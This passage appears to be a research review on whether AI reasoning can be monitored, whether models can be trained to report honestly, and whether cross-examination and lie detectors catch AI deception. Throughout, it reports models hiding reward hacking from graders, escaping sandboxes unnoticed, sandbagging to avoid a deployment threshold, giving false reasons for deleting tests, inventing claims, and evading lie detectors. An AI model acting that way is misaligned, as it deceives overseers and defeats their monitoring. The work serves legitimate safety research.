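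As a precaution, somebody can judge the actions without seeing the reasoning. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw only the result of each action judged that most of the results came from real systems, so the evidence was clear enough without the reasoning. A company could run one monitor on the actions alone and another on everything, and have a person review the cases where they disagree. The reasoning couldn't bias the first monitor, but that monitor would have little information about the purpose of a deleted test.

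### What changed during 2026

At the start of the year, there was reason to think models had little control over their chains of thought. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a problem from an existing test with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. Across 13 models, the share of chains of thought that followed the instruction ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often kept breaking the instruction even after noting in their reasoning that they were doing so.

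Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised the rate only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold in one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and software reinforces whatever scored well. OpenAI called the test a proxy. A model that can't avoid lowercase letters on request might still be able to leave out something that matters to it. Nobody understood why control was so low.

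Six months later, the low rates no longer held for OpenAI's best model, Astra, which obeyed such instructions in 60.9% of its chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking had obeyed them in only 1.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. The March figures also hadn't covered every strong model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, pointed out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any current model, and that nobody noticed at its release because the test did not exist yet.

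In December, AISI published its own measurements in Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, and summarised them in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The researchers found many of the properties that make monitoring possible to be weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reported the main figures:

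| What AISI measured | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest mathematics problems solved without written working, by the time a strong competition student would need | about 6 minutes at most | about 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to leave a simulated sandbox that succeeded without alerting a monitor of actions | under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2), 32% (an unnamed developer's model) |
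| Runs of one pre-release test in which the model considered that it might be in an evaluation | not reported | 96% (Claude Mythos 5.2) |

A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits what a model can reach. The 45% rate of unnoticed escapes comes from the weakest simulated sandbox and a pre-release model with its safeguards switched off. It excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so about 16% of all runs ended in an unnoticed escape (0.45 × 0.36). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. It had no data on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

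The mathematics result may matter most to an ordinary reviewer, who has little reason to think that a coding agent is trying to hide anything. The necessity argument applies only to tasks that exceed what the model can do without writing. If that limit has risen from six minutes of a student's work to 40, many more of the agent's decisions could leave no trace, even if it hides nothing. The true figure may be lower than 40. When AISI first tested Astra for OpenAI's system card, it put the limit at about 30 minutes and warned that some of the problems might have been in the model's training data.

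Asking the model to write more doesn't seem to help. When OpenAI instructed Astra to be less monitorable, monitors caught less, but instructing it to be more monitorable didn't improve monitoring. Astra also writes less reasoning by default than its predecessor. A reviewer who adds "explain each step as you go" to the agent's instructions may therefore get a tidier text that is no more informative.

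### Why models are becoming harder to read

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), OpenAI researchers measured how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control the one it writes, both of which should make monitoring harder. Models that were better at predicting text after their first stage of training could do more without a chain of thought, and some changes to a model's architecture also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers call the two measures imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

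Their result on reinforcement learning seems at odds with the one from March, in which control fell during such training. The March result came from one small model trained on mathematics, so the two need not conflict. But the difference suggests that "more training" is too coarse a description of the cause, and that the tasks' content and how developers score them may determine whether control rises or falls.

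If a grader can see a model's chain of thought and marks down attempts in which the model admits to cheating, training may teach the model to stop cheating or only to stop admitting it. Google examined this in a small training run that was not part of any product, and Cheng quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Among the cases where the model exploited flaws in the scoring, the share it did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Signs of such cheating in the solutions became 26% more common, while words about it in the reasoning became 61% less common. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the rate of mentions stayed roughly the same.

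Developers have accidentally let graders see models' chains of thought during training. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, this happened in part of the training of recent OpenAI models, and Anthropic made a similar mistake with several of its own. OpenAI's analysis found no clear damage to monitorability, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis.

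OpenAI's researchers attribute the decline in Astra's monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to pressure on the chain of thought or a change in architecture. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* questions this. It estimates that a model of Astra's general ability should be able to solve problems of five to nine minutes without writing out its reasoning, so a result of 30 minutes needs further explanation. Astra also uses a little recurrent depth, which passes information through the same layers more than once and so allows more steps of computation before each token. OpenAI considers its effect minimal. The essay also notes that monitorability fell most on tests where the model would have a motive to keep its reasoning private. That motive could explain the pattern, but those tests may also have needed the least written reasoning. The published evidence doesn't settle the question, which matters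 because developers can undo a training mistake or a design choice much more easily than they can give up intelligence.

### Who gets to read the reasoning

Everything so far assumes that the reader has the chain of thought, but most customers see a summary at best. Developers have commercial and security reasons for withholding the rest. A competitor can train a model on another model's reasoning, which is a form of distillation, and measures against such copying also make the reasoning harder to review. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, treats the protection of exact reasoning traces as a matter of cyber safety.

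Secrecy doesn't fully prevent such copying. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the outputs and reasoning summaries that customers of a closed model, GPT-5.6 Luna, can see. The small model's success rate on AppWorld, a set of tasks for agents, rose from 7% to 48%. In a separate experiment with an open model as the teacher, training on the actions alone raised it to 18%, and adding short summaries of the reasoning raised it to 35%. Summaries evidently preserve much of what helps a model do the task.

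A summary meant to convey the plan in a chain of thought may well leave out details a reviewer needs, such as an abandoned option, a moment of doubt, or a remark that a test was getting in the way. These omissions add to those in the chain of thought itself. If the chain of thought includes the real reason for deleting a test in 70% of cases, and the summary keeps it in 60% of those, the reviewer will see it in 42% of cases. Both percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how often any commercial product's summaries keep such a reason.

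### Transcripts too long for people

Even a reviewer with full access may not be able to read everything. The three investigators from METR and Redwood who spent six days on the Hugging Face incident had about 1,300 transcripts and tens of thousands of messages. Splitting the transcripts alone would have left each of them about 72 to read per day. They used AI agents to help with the analysis but found them unreliable.

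Developers routinely depend on models to review other models' work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's layered internal system. Probes first check the model's activations for warning signs. A model then reviews the session, an investigative agent looks into suspicious cases, and a further automated investigation follows before people respond. The human responders see only what the earlier layers pass on, so if the model at the second layer is convinced by a bad argument, the case may never reach them.

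An analysis agent's report may also be wrong, so the reviewer has to check it like any other work. For each claim that something happened, the reviewer can require an exact quotation and its position in the transcript. A text search will then expose any invented quotation. Omissions are harder to find. The reviewer can estimate how common they are by reading a random sample of transcripts in full, or by inserting a few known problems and counting how many the agent reports. If it reports only six of ten planted deletions, its failure to report any in the other transcripts is weak evidence that there are none.

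### Should developers try to keep it readable?

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever among others, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues describe readable reasoning as an opportunity that developers could easily lose. They recommend more research on monitoring, alongside other safety methods, and ask developers to consider how each decision about a model would affect its monitorability. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), a *Lawfare* article, O'Keefe and Winter argue on legal and political grounds that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that advances in capability must not reduce scrutiny.

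Others doubt that the opportunity will last. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that if greater capability is the only cause of the decline, monitoring is unlikely to survive another year unless somebody finds a way to improve it, and might not last six months. AISI had forecast erosion in May in *Loss of Oversight*, for which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. By December, AISI saw no sign that the trends would reverse on their own.

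The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first is a demand on developers and the second is a forecast. The demand makes sense only if developers can still affect the outcome. Google's small training run suggests that they can, at least by not letting graders see the reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports that extra training restored some monitorability in test models that had lost it. Neither result shows that good practice can offset a large increase in how much models do without writing it down.

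For now, AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. A company that relies on chains of thought to review its agents' work would do well to retest its monitor whenever the agents' model changes. A monitor that caught 80 of 100 bad deletions by last year's agent may catch far fewer by this year's, and the reviewers would see only that there were fewer alarms.

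## Can models be trained to report truthfully on their own work?

Developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, so they can train it to report truthfully only if the score depends on whether the report is true. The grader, usually another model, sees the task, the artifact and the explanation, but not what caused the artifact. Suppose the agent deleted the payment service's test because the test kept timing out. If the agent says that the test was obsolete, a grader that can't tell this is false will reward it as much as the true explanation. The grader may even reward the false explanation more, because the agent would have to admit to bad work in the true one.

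The reward that developers choose therefore matters a great deal. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines when training on checkable tasks teaches a model to make claims it can't support, and offers a way to predict this before training. Its experiments used small models on a synthetic task, a coding task and school mathematics, so it is unclear whether the method works for larger models or open-ended work.

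### Confessions

One remedy is to stop penalizing models for admitting failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes asking a model for a second output, a confession, after it has answered. The model lists the instructions and constraints its answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or close calls. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps the reward for its answer and earns more by admitting that it cheated.

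OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to make it cheat, disobey instructions or invent facts. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all answers, including those in which the model behaved well. If, for example, the model misbehaved in 20% of its answers, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those (4.4/20).

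The confession grader can be fooled too. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that models will still learn honesty because it is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating is more likely to earn the task reward. A false confession might also fool its grader half the time. But an honest confession may earn its reward far more often, because the model can easily show how it cheated and the grader can easily check.

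Training favours honesty when the grader is more likely to accept a true admission than a false denial. That seems likely for the deleted test if the log shows it failing just before the agent removed it. But suppose the agent chose three attempts because of a manager's remark and had no good reason of its own. The grader might accept a denial 99% of the time, because nothing contradicts it, but an admission only 95% of the time, because nothing confirms it, so training would favour the denial.

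OpenAI tested the argument by deliberately using a weak grader for both outputs. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which fooled the grader. Its confessions still became more accurate during training, and eventually it admitted nearly every failure. This is encouraging, but a model's motives are much harder to check than the word count of a sentence it has pointed to.

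Barak and colleagues later found that training made models more likely to admit plainly that they had failed an objective, but results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent misses, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it did so to stay below the threshold, so a reviewer would have learned what the model did but not why.

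Confession training therefore verifies only that a model admits faults a grader can recognise. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may honestly answer the questions people ask without revealing problems nobody thought to ask about. They also gave confessions to monitors used to detect the influence of hints and similar factors. In many cases, these monitors did worse than monitors that read the chain of thought, though confessions sometimes helped.

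Asking a model for a report seems to achieve less when the model hasn't been trained to write it honestly. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 logs in which a database query had never returned its results, each followed by a question that could be answered only with those results. The model had to write an answer and a structured record with a section for unresolved matters. In 70 cases, it wrote in the record that nothing was unresolved. Its answers in the same 70 cases also didn't mention the missing results, so the record revealed nothing that the answer had left out. The experiment used invented logs and only one model, at a low reasoning setting. The model also wrote the record together with its answer, whereas a confession is written afterwards.

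### Changing the task to test the explanation

Another approach is to measure what the model's output depends on and reward explanations that match the measurement. Suppose the agent says it chose three attempts because the payment provider rejects a fourth. The training software can remove the provider's limit from the task and run the agent again. If the explanation is right, the code should usually change.

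Suppose the agent chooses three attempts in 18 of 20 runs with the limit and in 17 of 20 without it. The limit made hardly any difference, so an explanation that names it scores badly. If removing the slow test reduces the count to 4 of 20, an explanation that names the test scores well. The check can give the wrong result when either reason alone would have been enough, because removing one changes nothing. It also measures what the model depends on over many runs, not what happened in the run that produced the reviewer's code.

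Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a training method. As in the hint test, they gave a model a question x with a cue and the same question x′ without it. A second model, the simulator g, read the reasoning r and the answer y to the first question and predicted the answer y′ to the second. The reasoning passed if the prediction was right:

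g(x, r, y, x′) = y′

When the reasoning failed, Hase and Potts had the model rewrite it to state the cue's influence, up to ten times, until the simulator predicted correctly. They then trained the model towards reasoning that passed and away from reasoning that failed. In one of their examples, a woman had eaten her husband's last donut, and a cue suggested that this was fine. Before training, the model agreed without mentioning the cue. Afterwards, its verdict was just as biased, but it wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and typically judged unacceptable, and that it would adjust its answer to match the user's view.

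On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, a monitor's detection of cue-driven answers rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. When the second question was a new one on a related subject, accuracy rose by only about 2 percentage points. A model can often pass the first kind of test just by stating that it followed the cue. The second kind requires reasoning that applies to cases nobody has described in advance, which is closer to what a reviewer wants.

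The reasoning may also improve without helping a reviewer who sees only the final answer. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) trained models to end their answers with a line stating which supplied information they had relied on. For example, when a model adopted an answer that a user had suggested, they asked the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave that answer at most once, and as not influential if it gave that answer three or four times. They then corrected the closing line to match and trained the model on the result.

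They scored each model by averaging how often it credited influential information and how often it correctly left other information uncredited. Guessing gives 0.50. Eleven leading models without this training scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on user suggestions. Training raised the small model Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.86. When the researchers instead trained that model to acknowledge influences in its reasoning, its reasoning scored 0.74 but its final answers scored only 0.50.

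*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to reinforcement learning. The model is rewarded for mentioning an inserted factor if and only if the factor changed its decision. All these methods check whether an explanation predicts behaviour. Because software can measure the behaviour, a persuasive explanation gets no extra reward unless it also predicts correctly.

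### Self-consistency as a general condition

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, treat such checks as cases of one condition. Ordinary training scores each output separately. They propose scoring related outputs together, with a function φ that measures how well they fit. For two inputs x₁ and x₂, training should raise the average of

φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂), with y₁ drawn from p(y | x₁) and y₂ from p(y | x₂).

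In the simplest version, the developer chooses a relation R between the inputs and a relation S that should then hold between the outputs. The function is 0 if the outputs meet this requirement and −1 if they don't:

φ = 1[R(x₁, x₂) → S(y₁, y₂)] − 1

The bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. For the retry limit, R could mean that the two tasks differ only in the provider's limit. S could mean that the code changes if and only if the first explanation named that limit as the reason. An agent that gives the provider's limit as its reason but writes the same code when the limit is absent gets −1.

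An agent could satisfy the condition by changing its explanation to admit that the limit was irrelevant, or by changing its behaviour to take the limit into account. Pres and colleagues consider both useful, and the second would make the agent's explanations more accurate about its future work. But an agent could also choose three attempts everywhere and always attribute this to habit, which would be consistent but useless. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training for helpfulness. They also warn that consistency doesn't guarantee honesty, particularly if people judge it by reading explanations.

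### Reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward a chain of thought for carrying information about the output that follows it. For each task x, the model writes 16 chains of thought, each followed by an output. The score for output o and its own chain of thought z is

log p(o | z, x) − log [average of p(o | zₖ, x) over all 16 chains of thought zₖ].

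Suppose the model gives its code change a probability of 0.9 after the chain of thought that produced it, but 0.3 on average across all 16 chains of thought. The score is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1 before an adjustment for length. If the model would probably have written the same change after any of the 16, the score is near zero. The method discourages reasoning that has little effect on the output, and it needs no labels showing which outputs are bad.

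Anwar and colleagues tried it with small models on tasks that offered a way to cheat, such as writing code that passed only the two tests the model could see. When they also rewarded the models for looking innocent to a monitor, the models learned to cheat while giving reasoning that looked legitimate. Adding the information reward kept the monitor's accuracy high and reduced cheating. In the coding task, it also raised the average score for complete reasoning from 1.67 to 2.60 on a scale from 0 to 4.

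They then tried to provoke gaming by telling a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of chains of thought that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. The information score rose only from 0.051 to 0.064, an increase they don't consider meaningful.

A bigger weakness for a reviewer is that false reasoning can predict an output as well as true reasoning can. "This test is obsolete, so I'll delete it" makes the deletion as predictable as "this test is in my way". Anwar and colleagues prove that a chain of thought must contain information about the output to help a monitor, but that containing it does not guarantee that the monitor is helped. Their method verifies only that the reasoning predicts the output.

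### Interpretability as the answer key

It would be better to check an explanation against the computation itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this for three narrow kinds of question about Llama-3.1-8B: what kind of text activates a given internal feature, how replacing some of the activations changes the output, and whether removing part of the input changes the answer. The researchers used interpretability tools to get the correct answers, then trained a copy of the model to give them.

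The copy's descriptions of features it had not seen in training scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to the reference descriptions. Reusing the description of the most similar training feature scored 58.5. A different model, Qwen3-8B, scored 70 after the same training. When the researchers used whole activations instead of single features, the copy scored 50 and Qwen scored 21 on a different measure. So a model seems to have some advantage in explaining its own kind of computation, though the trained copy was explaining the original model, whose weights stayed fixed.

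Agreement with internal measurements is the closest of these checks to the cause of an output, but no tool yet measures the reason for a choice such as making three attempts. The reference descriptions that serve as the answer key can also be wrong, because they come from an automated procedure. There are signs that some accurate self-reporting can develop without an answer key. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to make choices according to randomly generated preferences. The faithfulness of the model's reports about those preferences rose to 0.83 on the paper's measure, although it was never trained to report them.

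### From planted faults to real ones

In most of these experiments, researchers plant the influences or faults themselves so that they know what an honest report should contain. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) give the most striking evidence that honesty can spread beyond its training examples. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it sometimes answered a factual question wrongly and then admitted this when asked. They then gave it long tasks with a secret goal, such as sharing a user's location, and told it to keep the goal confidential. The original model always denied having such a goal, while the trained model nearly always admitted it. The trained model scored 0.98 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

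That is very different from school-level questions, but the secret goal was still planted in the model's context, so the model only had to disclose an instruction it could read. It did so whether or not it had followed the instruction. But nobody told the payment agent to delete a test, and its context may not state why it did.

In tests of other training methods, honesty spread less evenly. Hase and Potts's training worked on cues and subjects that the model had not seen, but it helped little with cues that argued against an option. They also saw no transfer between cues and related questions. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on user suggestions, its score for reporting the influence of software tools fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four types of information helped with some new types, but hardly at all with notes in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions.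 An agent on a payment service encounters all of these types of information, as well as others.

OpenAI's confession tests come closer to studying ordinary faults, because the model misbehaved on its own, though in situations designed to elicit misbehavior. The word-count trick also arose during training without anyone planting it. Since the confession grader needs no labels, developers could train confessions on all their ordinary tasks, which should make it harder for a model to learn to be honest only in tests.

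OpenAI found that when models failed to confess, the cause was almost always confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. Reviewers need the most help in these cases. Mythos 5, for example, kept writing that a real company's systems were simulated, and a model that accepts its own bad argument may not report a mistake.

To measure honesty about unplanted faults, someone has to find the faults without the model's help. Suppose a company audits its agent's past work and finds 30 harmful changes, 24 of which the agent had admitted. That is 80% of the faults the auditors found, but the rate for faults they missed could be much lower. A grader would probably have missed such faults in training too, so the agent could have denied them without losing reward.

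## Does cross-examination expose what a single answer hides?

Someone who describes a real event can answer further questions from memory, while someone who made it up has to invent each new detail, even for questions they didn't foresee, and keep it consistent with everything they have already said. A cross-examiner exploits this difference by asking linked questions, often of several witnesses separately, and looking for contradictions.

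Cross-examination appeals to reviewers because it doesn't require an honest producer. Suppose the agent says it lowered the payment service's retry limit because the bank caps attempts at three. The reviewer can ask where the agent found the rule, whether the cap includes the first attempt, and what happens after the third failure. An agent with the bank's rules in its context can look up the answers, but one that merely finds a cap plausible has to invent them, and may invent different ones each time.

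### One model examines another

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, automated the procedure for factual claims. One model, the examinee, makes a claim, and another, the examiner, tests it:

1. The examinee answers a question in the form of a claim, such as "The Greek god of marriage is Hera".
2. The examiner reads the claim and writes questions about it, which the examinee answers one at a time.
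3. The examiner reads the answers and may ask follow-up questions, for up to five rounds.
4. The examiner declares the claim correct or incorrect. If it gives no clear verdict, the claim counts as rejected.

In one example, the examinee named Hymenaeus when asked who the Greek god of marriage was, and the examiner rejected a claim about Hera. The same model can play both roles if it is given different instructions for each.

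Cohen and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each of four sets: LAMA and PopQA, which cover simple facts, TriviaQA, and Natural Questions, which contains real users' queries. The simplest baseline was to ask the model whether it was sure. The table shows the share of wrong claims that each method caught when ChatGPT examined itself three times and the majority verdict counted:

| Question set | "Are you sure?" | Cross-examination |
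|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 25.2% | 75.8% |
| TriviaQA | 17.9% | 80.8% |
| Natural Questions | 29.1% | 76.1% |
| PopQA | 35.7% | 84.0% |

Between 82% and 87% of the claims that the examiner rejected were wrong. Cohen and colleagues combined this precision with recall, the share of wrong claims that the examiner rejected, in an F1 score. Cross-examination scored 79 to 85 out of 100, while telling ChatGPT to answer "I don't know" when unsure scored 51 to 65. For GPT-3, they could also measure confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. That method scored 53 to 65, against 76 to 79 for cross-examination.

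An examination took six or seven questions on average. Cohen and colleagues credit the follow-up questions with much of the method's success, because removing them lowered GPT-3's F1 score on Natural Questions from 78.0 to 68.3. But the 78.0 comes from a majority vote of three examinations, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. If the version without follow-ups ran only once, repeating the examination helped far more than asking follow-up questions.

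The method failed mostly when the examinee's other answers were wrong too. Cohen and colleagues read a sample of 96 examinations by hand, and in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given at least one wrong answer. One such claim was that an octahedron has eight vertices. When the examiner asked how many it has, the examinee again said eight and added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six vertices, with four edges meeting at each, but the examinee's answers were consistent with each other because they describe a cube.

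### When the false answers agree

The models in that study are now outdated, but later work suggests that consistent errors have become a larger share of the problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. A method that measures how much the samples differ scored between 0.36 and 0.54 at telling these errors from correct answers, where guessing would score 0.5. For errors that varied between samples, it scored 0.82 to 0.92.

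Repeated questioning looks for answers that vary, so almost by definition it misses errors selected because they don't. More importantly, larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer errors that varied, but about the same number of consistent errors or slightly more. As models improve, repeated questioning may therefore find a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) asked two versions of Llama3-8B about a pregnant woman with a fever and joint pain, and shuffled the answer options. One version changed its answer when the order changed. The other always chose tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy. A reviewer who relied on consistency would have questioned the first version and trusted the second. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that existing methods for catching false statements mostly detect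 inconsistency, not error.

### Interrogating invented people

Long interrogations give a model more chances to contradict itself. Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PICon* on personas, models that play a person with a given age, job and family. They took their principles from a declassified CIA report on interrogation by the Hungarian secret police: ask connected follow-up questions, confront the subject with outside facts, and ask about the same events again. An automated questioner asked 80 personas from eight systems and 63 real people 50 questions each, then repeated the ten opening questions.

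One persona gave its spouse's name, later said that the person with that name had died in 2004, and then dated the marriage to 2018. The contradiction appears only when all three answers are combined, so comparing them two at a time would have missed it.

Even so, five of the eight systems contradicted themselves less often than the real people did. What gave them away was how rarely they answered the question:

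| Who answered | Answers free of contradiction | Questions that got a substantive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 94% | 86% |
| DeepPersona | 98% | 62% |
| Twin 2K 500 | 98% | 38% |
| Consistent LLM | 96% | 20% |
| Character.ai | 75% | 81% |

A witness can avoid contradictions by saying little, so Kim and colleagues scored evasiveness and consistency together. No system matched the real people by that measure. A reviewer should likewise count evasive answers as well as contradictory ones.

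The researchers also repeated the opening questions in new sessions, where the persona could not see its earlier answers. DeepPersona's answers matched 92% of the time, Character.ai's 55%, and Consistent LLM's 31%. The three best systems overall worked from text that the software placed in the model's context. Having that text to consult made their answers consistent, even though the person it described did not exist. An agent working from a compaction summary that wrongly calls a test obsolete can be just as consistent.

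Contradictions can still show a reviewer where to look. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 gave its user accurate tables from an experiment's result files. With equal confidence, it made three unsupported claims about the experiment's design, including a false description of what one program did. The user noticed inconsistencies, challenged them and established the error by checking the source documents. The model then admitted that it had made the claims up.

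### Catching a lie with unrelated questions

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, tried to detect lies without asking about the suspected lie. They counted a wrong answer as a lie if the model answered the same question correctly under ordinary instructions. GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when asked "Did you just lie?", and it reaffirmed its lies in more than 80% of follow-ups.

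Their detector instead asked 48 fixed yes-or-no questions. Half concerned lying, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie. Ten were factual, and 14 had no clear answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. The software reset the conversation after each question, so that no answer could influence the next. A simple classifier then turned the answers into a probability:

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁a₁ + … + w₄₈a₄₈))

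Here each a records whether one answer was yes or no. The researchers fitted the weights w and the constant b to about 1,800 examples in which GPT-3.5 either lied on instruction or answered honestly. They then applied the detector unchanged to other situations. The scores below give the chance that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing:

| What the detector had to catch | Score |
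|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 lying on instruction about new topics | above 0.99 |
| Two other models lying on instruction | 0.88 and 0.80 |
| GPT-3.5 lying to reach a goal, such as selling a dog of an unhealthy breed | 0.76 |
| A model agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |

The detector seems to measure a model's current disposition to lie, not whether it has already lied. Its output closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next answers, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.96. When the researchers inserted a false answer into an honest model's conversation, the detector did not flag a lie. It could also miss a real lie if the model was then told to be truthful. It could easily miss an agent that gave one convenient reason for deleting a test but is otherwise ready to answer honestly.

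In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) retested the method at AISI with 50 such questions and a new classifier for each model. They also trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user was female or a habit of doing badly on mathematics questions in English. The classifiers' median accuracy was 0.85 on the ordinary versions of these models when they were instructed to lie, but 0.50, no better than guessing, on the versions trained to lie.

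Training may not be the main reason for the drop. When Cooney and colleagues instructed a model to keep the secret about the user's gender, instead of training it to, the detector still performed little better than chance. The detector had apparently learned to recognise models that lie about trivia, which is a different task from hiding a belief.

Newer models admit to lying more often. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) got open models to make false statements in 12 settings, then had each model judge whether it had lied. Qwen3-235B distinguished its lies from its honest answers almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 to 0.99, while smaller models scored near chance.

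All the models did better when asked whether "the assistant" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role avoids breaking character. But the answer format also differed, since the basic third-person version asked for a rationale and a score out of 100, while the basic direct version allowed only a single letter. Extra training raised Gemma-3's score from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies used in that training, but only to about 0.70–0.75 on others.

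### A lie and an honest mistake can read the same

Some lies cannot be detected from the answers alone. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compared two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. Only one had the goal, so the same words were a lie from that model and true from the other. The researchers removed the chain of thought and trained a probe, a classifier that reads the model's activations. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Cooney and colleagues had found their own probes much weaker in this sort of test. The newer probe was trained on far more varied data and read many layers of the model at once.

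This is strong evidence that a follow-up question can reveal more through activations than through words, but only someone with access to the activations can use this method. The probe is also meant to detect statements the model believes are false, and an invented reason for a retry limit may not be one. Hopkins and colleagues make this point about their version of the hint test, which marked an answer with a star. They note that if the model has no access to the star's influence, there is no lie to detect.

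Scores for lie detectors also depend on knowing which statements were lies. Researchers at Google DeepMind argue that the field lacks examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels after a second check. A model that contradicts itself while playing a press officer may be lying, or the role may have changed what it treats as true.

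Using a lie detector during training can also teach a model to evade it. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports experiments in which one training method produced models that evaded the detector and deceived more than 85% of the time. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies, or when a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour.

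### Asking a copy that has not heard the objection

A witness who knows which answer is causing trouble can adjust the next one. Researchers ran into this problem in 2019 when they had people try out debate, a method in which two sides argue before a judge. The dishonest player would use a vague term in one sense to defend one step of the argument and in another to defend the next.

Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are actually four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If the opponent challenges the first count, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5; if the opponent challenges the second, the debater lists 5 and 7. Each answer looks fine alone, and a judge with little time may not notice that 5 appears in both.

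To fix this, the researchers let the opponent question an earlier copy of the debater, from before the challenge, and quote its answer to the judge. The opponent asks this copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy answers yes, the two ranges overlap and the total is wrong. If it answers no, the second range contains only one prime. The copy can't choose the more convenient meaning, because it has no information about which step the opponent will attack.

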